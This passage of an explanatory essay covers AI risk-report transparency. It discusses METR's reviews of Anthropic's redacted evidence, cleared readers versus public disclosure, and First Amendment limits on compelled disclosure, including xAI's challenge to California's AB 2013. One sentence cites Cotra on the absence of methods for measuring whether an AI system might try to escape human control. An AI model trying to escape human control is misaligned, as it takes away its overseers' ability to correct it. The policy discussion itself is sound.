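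METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The sentence in the public version may have been accurate, but readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was safely below a threshold it privately thought it might have crossed. They could not have learned of that doubt from the public report.

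The other report is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. ETV Bharat's news article *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) gives the main result, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

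Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a better argument than commercial interest alone, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead.

How much such redactions weaken a check depends on what is being checked. If it is whether a published total matches a database, one competent reader is nearly as good as a thousand, because they would all get the same answer. But experts could disagree about the pace of research. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so other experts might reach a different conclusion if they could see it.

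Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators because, she argues, the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and can't develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Her argument applies less to statistics on misuse and incidents, where an auditor mostly has to establish facts. But it would apply if an auditor had to decide whether a borderline case "materially increased" catastrophic risk, as California's definition requires.

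Each cleared reader also adds a place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May others had tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its system it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

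Trade secrets lose value with time, so a developer could combine the two remedies. A cleared reader could see the evidence now, and the public could see it in two or three years, when competitors have probably found the same methods. Researchers could then check whether the cleared reader had judged well. Illinois and California both require developers to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so much of this material would still exist.

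### Can a state compel companies to publish?

A law that makes a company publish something regulates what the company says. In the United States, companies can therefore challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Twitter relied on the same amendment when it sued to publish more than the government allowed. The outcome depends largely on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

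| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | The law can survive |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

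Courts used to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test to most factual disclosures by businesses. They have been stricter since 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law on what crisis pregnancy centres had to tell their clients, on the grounds that abortion was a controversial topic.

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked the state's law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate content, using categories the state had chosen. A lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals judges decided that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, because companies would have had to address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" such as hate speech and misinformation. They suggested a state could still require companies to publish their terms of service and existing moderation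 policies.

xAI is now challenging AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The company sued as the law took effect at the start of 2026 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend the law during the case. Among other things, it argued that the law was really aimed at rooting out certain kinds of bias in training data.

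Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March. He found nothing about bias in the law's requirements and thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare the models on the market. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient test. He said it was too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

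xAI's appeal is pending at the Ninth Circuit, and the law remains in force. In July the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief on California's side. Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and that xAI has not shown an undue burden. The parties were still filing briefs in August.

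Both sides have a reasonable concern. If a state can make a company report how much "misinformation" it allows, officials can use the answer to pressure the company to suppress opinions they dislike. But the Knight First Amendment Institute objects that if companies can refuse to publish even plain facts about their products, the firms that build AI systems also decide what the public learns about those systems.

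Most of the figures in the revealing version of the invented report are closer to facts than to opinions. A company can state how many accounts it closed, or what share of conversations its filters covered, without taking a political position. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, tie the disclosure to a product, and avoid imposing the government's view of contested issues. By that standard, a summary of how dangerous a model is, which California's SB 53 requires, looks more vulnerable to a legal challenge than a count of closed accounts, although no court has ruled on it.

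An estimate of successful misuse falls in between, because somebody has to define misuse. A law that let each company apply its own published definition would be safer in court, but readers couldn't then compare companies. Developer A might count every request for a fake invoice as fraud, while Developer B counted only those in which the user named a victim. If the state gave both companies the same planted cases, readers could compare the share each company's filters blocked, though the state would still have to decide which cases to plant.
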